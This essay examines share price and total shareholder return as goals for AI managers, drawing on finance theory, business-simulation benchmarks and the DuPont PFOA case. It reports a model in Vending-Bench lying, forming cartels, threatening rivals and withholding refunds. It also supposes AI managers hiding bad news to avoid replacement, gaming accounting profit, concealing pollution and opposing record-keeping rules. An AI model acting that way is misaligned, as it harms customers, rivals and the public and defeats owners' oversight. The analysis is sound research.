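# Share price and total shareholder return as training objectives for AI managers

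## Share price and shareholder return as goals for an AI manager

A company's share price is the price at which investors trade one of its shares. Shareholders judge chief executives by that price, and boards tie a large part of executive pay to it. It could also serve as the goal of an AI manager, meaning an AI system that makes the decisions a company's chief executive would otherwise make, such as what to charge, what to invest in and when to borrow. The price is attractive as a goal because it is public, it changes daily, and the company's owners already care about it. Whether it would make a good goal depends partly on a finance question, whether the price tracks what the company is worth, and partly on an AI question, what a capable system does to a number when its makers reward it for raising that number.

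### Price, value and return

A company's market value, or market capitalisation, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Its fundamental value is the present value of the cash it will pay its shareholders, with each payment discounted for delay and risk. Nobody can observe fundamental value, because the payments lie in the future. The market price combines investors' estimates of it, and is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing wanted. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021) models this gap by treating a company's decisions to buy back its own shares as a learning problem in which the learner observes only a proxy for the true reward, the value created in each period.

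Total shareholder return (TSR) is the gain on a share over a period, counting dividends, as a fraction of the starting price:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{(P_1 - P_0) + D}{P_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting price, $P_1$ the ending price, and $D$ the dividends paid in between. A share that goes from 100 to 108 and pays 3 in dividends has a TSR of 11%. According to Morrison Foerster's *2023 Guide to REIT Executive Compensation*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes this formula for the performance graph in annual reports, with the added assumption that shareholders reinvest their dividends in more shares.

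Market value and TSR are different goals. Suppose the company in the example has one million shares, so its market value rises from 100 million to 108 million, a gain of 8%. If it also sells 100,000 new shares at 108, its market value becomes 118.8 million, up 18.8%. TSR is still 11%, because the new money came from the new investors and made no existing shareholder richer. Paying a dividend takes cash out of the company and so tends to lower its market value, but TSR counts the dividend as part of the gain. A manager whose goal is market value therefore has a reason to sell shares and hoard cash that a manager whose goal is TSR lacks.

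### Why boards use TSR, and why they compare it with other companies'

An 11% return is unimpressive in a year when every competitor returned 15%. Relative TSR accounts for this by comparing a company's TSR with that of an index or a group of similar companies, as a difference or as a rank. Here the company is four percentage points behind its competitors.

Relative TSR is now the most common measure of its kind in large American companies. Colucci (2025), in *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design*, found it in 58% of the performance share awards that S&P 500 companies give their chief executives. These awards promise shares, and the number delivered depends on results. According to Colucci, boards like relative TSR because it does not depend on targets that the company sets for itself, it links executives' pay to shareholders' returns, and investors and their advisers understand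 it easily. Colucci also warns that market-wide forces, interest rates and industry cycles can still affect the result. The comparison removes only the effects that the company and its peers share, so if the peer group is badly chosen, luck still affects the result a good deal.

Absolute and relative returns each correct a weakness in the other. If pay depends only on relative returns, a chief executive who loses shareholders 20% while rivals lose 30% collects a bonus. Pay based only on absolute returns rewards executives for a rising market, whatever their skill. A performance share award with a relative TSR condition combines the two measures, since relative TSR sets how many shares the executive receives and the share price sets what each one is worth. *Pay Design Trends from 2026 Proxies* (2026) describes large companies adjusting other long-term awards for relative TSR, to offset the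 effect of market-wide rises and falls.

Boards also face outside pressure to tie executive pay to total shareholder return (TSR). The SEC's 2022 pay-versus-performance rule requires most listed American companies to publish a table showing executive pay beside cumulative TSR for up to five years, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, compares a chief executive's relative pay with the company's relative TSR, according to Chase, Wright and Pappas in *What 2025 ISS Say on Pay Opposition May Signal*. A board that already ties pay to relative TSR runs less risk of a poor result on that test.

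### Four ways to give an AI manager the goal

Human executives try to raise the share price because their pay depends on it and they want the money. The median chief executive in the S&P 500 received about $17.5 million for 2025, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (Mishra, 2026). But the price is only a means to the money, so an executive who is already rich, or who fears prison or disgrace, may decide that the last few points of return are not worth the trouble. An AI manager doesn't need pay to support a household, so it has to be given the goal in some other way.

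**The price as reward.** In reinforcement learning, an AI system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training process adjusts the system so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Over many rounds the system acquires a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) writes that total as the expected value of

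$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in period $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one period later counts today. For an AI manager the situation would be the state of the company and its markets, the actions would be business decisions, and the reward might be each quarter's TSR.

Training adjusts an AI manager directly, without using pay as an incentive, until it makes the kinds of decisions that raised the share price. The resulting system may not have the share price as its goal. Its decisions might instead track profit, analysts' approval, or anything else that moved with the price during training, and the difference would show only once the two stopped moving together.

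**An owner can put the goal in the prompt** by telling a language model to maximise TSR over the next three years. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the owner can change the instruction overnight. The goal is added to whatever earlier training instilled, including any habits of honesty or caution, and the model has to interpret it as it would any other request. The nearest human equivalent is a target with no bonus attached. Business simulations usually set goals this way. For example, *CoffeeBench* (2026) prompts its agents to maximise net income.

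**A score for choosing between systems.** A company could try out several AI managers, in simulation or on small subsidiaries, and appoint whichever produced the highest return. This changes no individual system and works even if the systems have no information about the score. Yet it favours whatever traits produced the high score, including traits nobody was looking for. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) describes an example from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business from the testing firm Andon Labs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model the firm had tested, but it also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and withheld refunds. A buyer who looked only at the earnings would have picked it. Boards also hire humans on their track records, but a ruthless AI system, unlike a ruthless human, can run a thousand companies at once.

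An owner can threaten to replace the AI system if the share price lags, much as a virtual board could dismiss OpenAI's GPT-4o in a 2024 simulation that cast it as a chief executive. A human who is dismissed loses income and reputation, so the threat motivates a human manager in mostly the same way as pay. Its effect on an AI system depends on whether training left the system with a tendency to avoid replacement. If it didn't, the threat only makes the instruction more emphatic. A system that does have this tendency may also hide bad news to avoid being replaced.

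Real deployments will combine training, selection and instructions. A developer might train a model partly on simulated businesses, a customer might then choose it for its benchmark score, and the prompt might name a target return. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because a finding about a model told to raise the share price is only weak evidence about one trained to raise it.

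### The questions Armour and Eidenmüller put

Corporate law is mostly designed to stop managers from serving themselves at shareholders' expense. In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the legal scholars John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller (2019) argued that this concern fades when an algorithm manages the company, because algorithms pursue the goals people set for them "precisely and thoroughly". They expected the difficulty of setting the right goal to become a central issue instead.

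Their example is German law, which requires a management board to act in the best interests of the company. Human directors can work with that vague phrase, but a programmer writing a goal function has to be more specific. The programmer must decide to what extent the share price should be the goal and over what time horizon, which other goals count and how to measure them, what happens when goals conflict, and what additional constraints the system must observe. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant if its main goal were a short-term rise in its share price.

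Armour and Eidenmueller add that the questions are easier where the law accepts a single financial target such as shareholder value. Legal systems differ on this. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, sorts the common-law countries' versions of the duty into four models, which run from shareholder primacy, where the shareholders' interest comes first, to a stakeholder value model that gives employees and others much more weight. A pure TSR goal sits easily with the shareholder primacy end of that range and badly with the other. (Armour and Eidenmueller would have the law itself confine such companies to a permitted range of goals.)

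The premise that "algorithms pursue set goals" is a good description of a system whose designers wrote the goal as a formula and optimised it, but a poor one of a language model given its goal in a prompt. Such a model may misread the goal, forget it after a few hundred simulated days, or weigh it against other things it learned in training. The old worry about managers with aims of their own has therefore not entirely gone away, though an AI manager's aims would come from training rather than greed.

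### Practice in late 2026

Nobody has published an account of an AI manager that runs a real company after training on that company's share price. The closest work is a finance paper, *AlphaManager* (Campello, Cong and Zhou, 2023). *AlphaManager* builds a model of corporate America from data and uses reinforcement learning inside it, with growth in market value as the reward.

The researchers first trained a neural network on quarterly records of about 20,000 US-listed companies from 1976 to 2023 to predict a company's next quarter from its present state and its managers' decisions. They then trained a second network to make nine of those decisions, including borrowing, acquisitions, research spending and dividends. The second network was trained only in simulation. It proposed decisions, the first network predicted the resulting market value, and the reward was the predicted growth in that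 value, over one quarter in one version and eight quarters in another.

The paper reports that the one-quarter version beat real managers by 10.1% a quarter (in the introduction) or 12.02% (in the results section), and that the eight-quarter version beat them by 8.7%. A gain of 12% a quarter compounds to about 57% a year, which is high enough to be suspicious. The gains are predictions by the same kind of network that supplied the reward, and on data it had not trained on, that network explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in market value growth, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. To guard against unreliable predictions, Campello and colleagues trained ten additional networks, penalised decisions on which the networks disagreed, and counted only the lowest predicted reward. This helps with decisions unlike anything in the records, but much less with errors that all the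 networks share because they learned from the same history.

With one-quarter market value as the goal, the system favoured more equity and less debt. With enterprise value (market value plus debt minus cash) as the goal, it recommended keeping borrowing steady or raising it slightly. Selling shares automatically raises market value but doesn't change enterprise value, so the 100,000 new shares may explain part of this difference. They can't explain all of it, because the system also recommended higher dividends, which lower market value.

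Language-model agents, meanwhile, mostly face goals in cash or profit:

| Benchmark | What the agent runs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| *CEO Arena* | A company in a market with rivals, 500 days | Final cash plus the liquidation value of stock, minus the company's initial enterprise value |
| *Business Arena* | A cross-border shop | Final profit or net worth |
| *CEO-Bench* | A start-up, 500 days | Cash on hand |

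*CEO Arena* (2026) uses its scores to rank eight language models, which makes it a case of choosing between systems. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, found a ninefold spread in final net worth among 15 models, with the best well behind strategies designed by humans. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), only three models ended their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with, and all the models trailed a simple rule-based program. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put models in charge of a company's finances for 132 simulated months, and only 16% of runs lasted to the end. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, grade how well a model moves capital between business units, using fixed rules about what a sensible plan looks like rather than the money it makes.

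Stronger models have come out since several of these tests, so the shortfalls may not last. The larger limitation is that the money scores come from the simulator's own ledger. The simulator simply records the cash held at the end of day 500, but a share price depends on what investors believe about the future, and a manager can inform, impress or mislead them. These benchmarks are decent evidence on whether an AI system can run a business towards a financial number, but they provide very little evidence on what it would do to investors.

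Outside simulation, the most advanced public case is Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and have an AI system double the business's revenue within six months (PYMNTS, *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, 2026). By November the system, Steve, was running three businesses that Skyfall had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose 127.7% at one and was 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI says the second business has stabilised after five years of decline. A human owner sets the goals and permissions, and software checks each action against the owner's rules before it runs, so a small refund might go through automatically while a larger one waits for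 approval.

Revenue is a cruder proxy than share price, because a company can increase its sales by selling at a loss. But Skyfall owns these businesses outright, so they have no daily market price. Only listed companies can use share price as a goal, and the law still requires human involvement in running them. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every board member to be a natural person.

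## The case for market value as the single goal, and the costs it omits

An owner could give an AI manager several goals, such as good returns, safe products, secure jobs and clean rivers, but these goals can conflict. Suppose closing an old plant would create 5 million in value for the owners and eliminate 200 jobs. An instruction to maximise both value and employment doesn't settle whether to close the plant, and the manager can defend either choice by citing the goal that supports it. Jensen (2001) argues in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective.

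That argument supports having a single goal but doesn't establish which one. A manager could instead maximise value to the owners plus 30,000 for every job kept, and would then keep the plant open, because its 200 jobs would count for 6 million. To justify market value, Jensen argued that two centuries of economics imply that society is best off when each company maximises its total market value, provided that there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the decision). Roughly, in competitive markets a company pays for labour and steel about what they are worth in their next best use, and customers pay no more for the product than it is worth to them. A profit then means that the company turned less valuable things into more valuable ones. Total market value, which counts the company's debt as well as its shares, adds up those gains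 over the company's whole future.

The first step applies almost literally to a system trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process needs one number per period. A language model with several goals in its prompt can get by without one. Replacing a human manager with an AI does less to support the second step. One worry about human managers with several goals is that they answer to nobody, because they can always cite some goal to excuse what they did. An owner who writes the 30,000 into a formula removes that excuse and can check afterwards what the system did with the formula. So using an AI manager strengthens the case for an explicit goal much more than the case for market value. Market value still has the advantage that the owner doesn't have to invent the weights.

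### Who keeps the score

Another advantage of the share price is that outsiders set it. A trader who discovers that a company is better run than its price implies can buy shares and profit when the news spreads. Research costs money, so it is profitable only if the trader can buy many shares without immediately driving up the price. That requires many other people who trade for reasons unrelated to the company's value, such as paying for a house. In a busy market, therefore, more traders do research, and their orders move the price to reflect what they have learned.

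Holmstrom and Tirole (1993), in *Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring*, showed that a company's share price contains information about performance that nobody could extract from its present or future profits. If a manager builds an excellent factory and an earthquake flattens it a year later, the profits never reflect the good work, but the share price before the earthquake did. Their model also implies that this benefit depends on who owns the company. When a founder keeps most of the shares, there is less trading and investors have less incentive to research the company. A business absorbed by a larger company loses its own share price.

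Accounting profit is much easier for a manager to alter than market value. If a machine costs 100 and the accounts spread that cost over five years, it reduces profit by 20 a year. If the manager changes the estimate to ten years, it reduces profit by only 10, so reported profit rises by 10 although nothing has changed in the factory. Some ways of raising profit also damage the company. If it cancels research that costs 10 and would have brought in 15 in present value, it reports 10 more profit this year but is worth 5 less. A system trained on profit would probably find both tricks, since both raise the reward and neither requires running the business any better. If it also keeps the books, it can skew thousands of small estimates at once.

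Traders with their own money at stake have a reason to see through this, although they rely partly on the same accounts. Even if they always succeeded, so that market value exactly equalled fundamental value, a manager who maximised market value would have reasons to do things that most people, including the shareholders, would regret.

### DuPont's incinerator

From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon, and released PFOA into the air, ground and drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of internal documents disclosed in litigation to reconstruct a decision the company made in 1984.

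By then DuPont's staff knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and accumulated in human blood. Around 1981 the company had monitored seven pregnant employees who worked with it. Two of their babies had eye and nostril defects, and DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains in the area and found PFOA in it. Executives met to consider giving up PFOA or using equipment to cut the emissions, but they carried on as before and doubled production.

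Shapira and Zingales put a 1984 present value on each part of the choice:

| Item | Present value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from using PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Cost of an incinerator to cut emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to neighbours' health | $369 million |
| Legal sanctions DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The incinerator figure comes from a memo of the 1984 meeting, which put the cost at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The total appears to include running costs forever. Switching the incinerator off in 2013 would reduce the cost to about $15 million. The harm figure is deliberately low, covering only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and excluding all environmental damage.

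The sanctions look small because they came late. DuPont paid roughly $1.1 billion between 1997 and 2017, more than half of it in the final year. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984.

For society the incinerator was a bargain, at about $19 million to prevent $369 million of harm. For shareholders it was worth buying only if

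$$p \times \$100\text{ million} > \$18.8\text{ million}$$

where $p$ is the probability that someone would detect the pollution and hold DuPont liable. The break-even probability is about 19%. At 10%, skipping the incinerator saves $18.8 million and adds $10 million in expected sanctions, so the company is worth $8.8 million more. An exactly correct share price would reflect that gain. The neighbours' $369 million enters the price only through the part of it that DuPont expects to pay.

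Shapira and Zingales think the probability that DuPont would have to pay was below 19%, because four unlikely things had to happen first. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbours' side. DuPont's insiders wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's supreme court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the neighbours' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study with 65,000 participants instead of handing it out in small cheques. If each had an even chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6%.

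This calculation probably understates the risk of getting caught, because it covers only the way DuPont was caught, and there were others. Better evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency. When it offered chemical companies a limited amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so hidden risks were evidently common. The 19% break-even probability also leaves out the cost of a damaged reputation. If DuPont had expected to lose another $100 million that way, the figure would have been about 9%.

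The documents show that staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so ignorance is a poor explanation. But the documents don't show that the executives did this arithmetic or consciously decided to harm anyone. DuPont's executives also held share options, and most of its directors were in a bonus plan funded out of earnings. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI manager with the same goal. The delay might matter even more in training, because a system rewarded on quarterly returns from 1984 onwards would have received more than a hundred rewards before the largest sanction.

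Assuming a perfect price means assuming that traders know all about the pollution. They could hardly know this without lawyers hearing of it too, which would raise the odds of detection.

### Gambling with the creditors' money

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to cover the company's debts. If the company's assets are worth less than it owes, the shares are worth nothing and the creditors take the remaining loss. The value of the shares is therefore

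$$E = \max(A - D,\ 0)$$

with $A$ the assets and $D$ the debts. Take a company with assets of 100 and debts of 60, and offer its manager a gamble that leaves assets of either 170 or 10, with equal odds.

| | Before | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average after the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 170 | 10 | 90 |
| Creditors' share | 60 | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Shareholders' share | 40 | 110 | 0 | 55 |

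The gamble reduces total value by 10 on average, but it raises the value of the shares by 15 because it takes 25 from the creditors. A manager who maximises the share price therefore accepts it. Once the manager has committed to the gamble, 55 is the correct value of the shares, so traders who pay that price are not making a mistake.

Under Jensen's own version of the goal, the gamble counts as a loss, because total market value, shares plus debt, falls from 100 to 90. This version is hard to implement because few companies' debts trade as often as their shares do. An owner might therefore count the debt at its face value of 60, as company accounts generally do. On that measure the gamble raises the total from 100 to 115, so it would count as a gain.

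The temptation is strongest near bankruptcy. If the same company had assets of 300, the gamble would leave it with either 370 or 210. The value of the shares would fall from 240 to an average of 230, so the manager would refuse. Human executives have reasons to refuse even in the first case, because they would lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy. Shareholders often complain about this caution, but creditors benefit from it. An AI manager trained only on the share price may have no such reason to refuse.

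Banks and bondholders can protect themselves to some extent. They can charge more interest, demand collateral or forbid certain risks in the loan contract, and if they expect gambling they will lend on worse terms, which costs the shareholders money in advance. People who live next to a chemical plant never signed a loan contract. Suppose a company has assets of 100, no debts, and a 5% chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 50, but the company can pay at most 100, so its expected liability is only 5. A safety system that costs 10 and prevents the accident would save society 40 and reduce the company's value by 5. A manager who maximises market value would not install it, even if courts caught every offender and awarded damages in full. (Compulsory liability insurance is one way to close this gap.)

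### What the shareholders want

Shareholders may not want the highest share price, even if a manager works only for them and not for outsiders such as creditors and neighbours. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that the people who own companies, often through funds, also pay extra for electric cars, fair trade coffee and free-range chicken to avoid harming others. It would be odd if they wanted their companies to ignore such harm completely.

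In their example a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Each shareholder attaches some weight, between 0 and 1, to a dollar of harm done to other people. The clean policy costs $50 in profit and prevents $60 of harm, so a shareholder votes for it if the weight is above

$$\frac{150 - 100}{60} = \frac{5}{6}$$

Many people would fall short of that threshold, but the one in the DuPont case is far lower. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million and prevented $369 million of harm, so a shareholder who valued a neighbour's dollar at six cents would have voted to build it even with no chance of detection.

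The classic objection comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to individuals. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity. A company is no better than its shareholders at giving money away, so it may as well pay the money out and let them donate it. The argument fails when only the company can prevent the harm cheaply. DuPont's shareholders could not have used the money saved on the incinerator to remove PFOA from their neighbours' blood.

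Hart and Zingales doubt that the share price already includes these ethical preferences. It would if investors paid less for shares in companies they disapproved of, as some models of ethical investing assume, but Hart and Zingales note that many decent people own tobacco shares. In their model, people care about harm only when they feel responsible for it, so someone who would vote against polluting will still pay full price for shares in a company that already pollutes. The evidence they offer for this is suggestive at best. In one experiment, 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew that a fundraiser might be calling.

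If that is how people behave, a company can end up polluting although most of its shareholders oppose it. Say a company, treated as a single share for simplicity, is worth $100 if it is clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money offers the clean company's shareholders $120 per share, and announces that anyone who holds out will be forced to sell at $110 once the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder reasons that one decision will not change the outcome. Selling at $120 is better than being forced to sell at $110 if the bid succeeds, and if it fails, the shareholder can buy back at $100. So they all sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty policy and makes $30. Nobody has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company, because the buyer would pay $150 for a company worth only $100 once clean. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

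Hart and Zingales also say that the drift may be weaker than it once was, since American law now makes such two-price offers difficult and companies' takeover defences effectively force a bidder to win a vote. The drift that remains comes partly from many directors' belief, which Hart and Zingales think is mistaken, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, notes that some shareholders now press companies to take environmental and social actions that may reduce market value, which is hard to explain if shareholders care only about the share price.

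The drift can also occur in companies without a stock market listing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers that gave their boards unusual powers to put a social mission ahead of profit. It argues that both companies restrained their shareholders but overlooked everyone else with a stake in future profits, such as employees paid in equity and large technology suppliers. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the staff and Microsoft got him reinstated. Humans run both companies, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI managers. But it suggests that if an owner gave an AI manager a broader goal, people paid in shares would still press for a narrower one.

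With market value as the reward, the system would choose the $150 from the start, without any drift. Hart and Zingales would rather have shareholders vote on such policies and have managers follow the result. But shareholder welfare isn't quoted daily, as a share price is. They call it a "very slippery concept to define and measure", and they concede that managers can use vague ethical goals to disguise self-interest, a concern close to Jensen's starting point. A vote avoids the measurement problem when the choice is as clear as whether to build an incinerator, but it would be a clumsy way to settle the thousands of smaller decisions an AI manager makes in a week.

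### Leaving the harms to the law

The best reply to these objections is that governments should fix the problem, rather than managers. Governments can tax pollution, ban dangerous practices and make companies pay for the damage they do. If they set the charge equal to the harm, the harm becomes a cost to the company, and a manager who maximises market value will avoid it whenever avoidance is cheaper. A tax of $369 million on DuPont's emissions in 1984 would have made the $18.8 million incinerator clearly worth buying. The manager keeps a single measurable goal, while elected governments decide how much clean water is worth. Many economists seem comfortable with companies maximising profit. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists denied that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities, and 30% agreed that it does.

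Setting the charge correctly is difficult when detection is slow and uncertain. With a 10% chance of detection, a sanction worth $188 million in 1984 would have been enough to make the incinerator financially worthwhile, which is equivalent to about $4.1 billion if paid in 2017. For DuPont's expected payment to match the whole harm, that sanction would have had to be about $81 billion, and limited liability limits what any company can pay. Some harms are also hard to write into law, and Hart and Zingales give the example of a rule that companies must treat their workers with dignity.

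A deeper problem is that the reply treats the law as fixed, when companies help to make it. According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont helped shape the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which exempted chemicals already in use, including PFOA. The act also relied on companies to report damaging information about their own products, which gave DuPont a reason not to look for any. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The company numbered the copies of one internal memo so that it could collect and shred them. It also held workshops for staff on what not to write down, and hired former regulators.

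All of these can raise market value. If a legislature were about to pass the $369 million tax, DuPont would respond by building the incinerator, so the tax would cost it only $18.8 million. A manager who maximises market value would therefore spend up to $18.8 million to stop a law that saves other people $369 million. Concealment can also raise market value. If the chance of detection is 30%, expected sanctions are $30 million and the incinerator is worth buying. If secrecy can cut that chance to 10%, expected sanctions fall to $10 million, and secrecy is the cheaper option as long as it costs less than $8.8 million. An accurate share price would rise in both cases, so a training process that rewards a higher share price would reinforce both decisions.

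Friedman's condition was that companies conform to the basic rules of society, both in law and in ethical custom. It is less clear whether this rules out lobbying. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, a talk based on his paper with Hart, Zingales (2019) asks whether the investor Carl Icahn, for example, should abstain from lobbying even if this reduces value. A human manager may hesitate over that question, but a system whose only goal is the share price has no reason to. Even the requirement to obey the law has to come from outside that goal, as the illegal cartels in Vending-Bench illustrate.

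Fear of disgrace does not always restrain human managers, however, and it did very little in DuPont's case. Shapira and Zingales looked for damage to the reputations of those who made the decisions of the 1980s, and found that they had died or retired by the time the story came out, or that the press did not mention them. Internal emails did much to defeat DuPont's defence, so an AI manager might be easier to catch if its owner had to keep complete records of its messages and reasoning. But the manager would have a financial reason to oppose a record-keeping rule too.

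### Gains at rivals' expense

Companies also impose losses on one another, and most law deliberately allows this. A bakery that loses customers to a better bakery has no legal claim against it. *CEO Arena*, published in September 2026, measured such effects for AI managers. Its eight simulated companies start with identical resources and compete for the same customers, and each manager revises prices, stock, marketing, research and capacity every week. The researchers ran each market once with a given language model in charge of one company, and again with a simple rule-based program in its place. The other seven managers stayed the same but were free to respond differently. The difference between the two results shows what the model earned for its own company and how its presence affected the other seven.

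Four of the eight models earned more for their own company than the program did. The figures are averages over three versions of the market, in thousands of dollars:

| Model | Own company | Seven rivals combined | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |

The sharpest contrast is between the two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra. A board that looked only at its own company's gain would slightly prefer Sol, but Sol's presence left the eight companies together worse off, while Astra's left them much better off. Every market with all eight models still lost money overall, so Astra shrank the total loss. From the companies' records, the researchers suggest that Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity and took customers from its rivals. Astra trimmed inventory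 and unused capacity, and its rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in sales.

The simulation included only three versions of a market, and Sol lowered the total in only two of them. Unlike a share price, the score gives no value to capacity, reputation or unfinished projects, although investors would pay for all of these and Sol had been buying some of them. The models had instructions to earn money but no training on the score. The simulation has no regulators, so the models had no laws to break or influence.

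More importantly, a loss to the eight companies isn't necessarily a loss to society, because the score leaves out customers. Customers may have gained more than the companies lost if Sol forced its rivals to offer better products or lower prices, but probably not if it mainly outspent them on advertising. Likewise, Astra's result isn't necessarily good for society, because rivals that spend less on competing may be more profitable but serve their customers worse.

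The distinction matters less to shareholders. Many own shares in most companies in an industry, and an investor with equal stakes in all eight would have lost money when one of them appointed Sol. Hart and Zingales discuss what would happen if managers served that investor by maximising the combined value of all the companies. Such managers would avoid some wasteful fights, but they could also exploit their joint monopoly power without any agreement for the antitrust authorities to find. Jensen's case for market value assumed no monopoly.

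## What market efficiency must mean for the price to work as a reward

The DuPont calculations took the share price to be exactly right. The usual reason for trusting a real share price is market efficiency, the degree to which prices reflect available information. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, distinguished three forms of it, according to which information the price reflects:

- In the weak form, the price reflects all past prices, so nobody can profit by studying charts.
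- In the semi-strong form, it also reflects everything else that is public, such as annual reports and earnings announcements.
- In the strong form, it reflects everything that anybody knows, including the company's own managers.

Suppose an AI manager discovers that a factory will have to close. In a market that is efficient only in the weak form, the price may take weeks to adjust after the company announces the closure. With semi-strong efficiency, it adjusts as soon as the company makes the announcement, and with strong efficiency, it has already fallen by then. Fama reported no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. He called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true.

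### Hard to predict is not the same as right

People use "efficient" for two different claims. One is that nobody can reliably predict which shares will do better than their risk warrants. The other is that prices are close to fundamental value. It is easy to slide between them. Collins, in *The efficient markets hypothesis*, goes from prices that reflect all available information to prices that reflect fundamental value in two consecutive sentences. Most of the classic tests address the claim about prediction. In Fama's notation, they check whether

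$$E[\,r_{t+1} - \bar{r}_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t\,] = 0$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the next period's return, $\bar{r}_{t+1}$ is the return that investors require for the risk, and $\Phi_t$ is the information available today. Fundamental value does not appear in the equation.

A share can pass this test for centuries while its price is badly wrong. Suppose investors require a return of 8% on a share that will pay a dividend of 4 next year, with dividends expected to grow by 4% a year. Its fundamental value is 4 / (0.08 − 0.04) = 100. If it always trades at twice that value, at 200, the buyer gets 2% in dividends and 4% in growth, or 6% a year instead of 8%. Strictly, the missing two points violate the equation. But if the share's return varies by about 20 percentage points from year to year, betting against it would offer little profit for the risk, and an investor would need some 400 years of data to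 distinguish the two-point gap clearly from chance.

A reward for an AI manager needs something closer to the claim about value, although it doesn't need the price level to be right. If the manager chooses between policies A and B, the difference in price is

$$P_A - P_B = (V_A - V_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

where $V$ is fundamental value and $e$ is the error in the price. An error that is the same under both policies cancels out. Even the share that always trades at double its value gives a nearly usable reward, because a decision that raises value by 1% also raises the price by 1%. (The main exception is that selling new shares at 200 becomes very attractive.) The trouble starts when the error depends on what the manager does. Suppose investors pay double only for companies with a fashionable name. The manager can then double the price by renaming the company, and traders will find the renamed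 company's shares just as hard to bet against as before.

So the case for using the price as a reward needs four premises:

1. The price is the best estimate of value that the available information allows.
2. Investors can see what the manager does, or at least what comes of it.
3. The manager's control over information does not bias the estimate.
4. The price does not depend on what the board will do in response to it.

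### Whether the price is the best estimate

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all information if some of it is costly to obtain. Suppose it costs 100,000 to find out whether a company's new production line works. If the price already reflected the answer, anybody who paid for the research would lose 100,000. So nobody would pay, and the price would never reflect the answer. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough that investors can earn back the cost of their research by trading on it.

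The mispricing needed to make research profitable depends on how much a trader can buy before the price moves. A trader who can buy 5 million worth of shares needs a mispricing of at least 2% to recover the 100,000 spent on research. For a company worth 1 billion, that is 20 million, and an AI manager may make thousands of decisions whose effects are smaller than that. This limits the price's accuracy but doesn't by itself favour bad decisions over good ones. The required mispricing also shrinks as research gets cheaper. If an AI system can do the same research for 1,000, a mispricing of 0.02% is enough.

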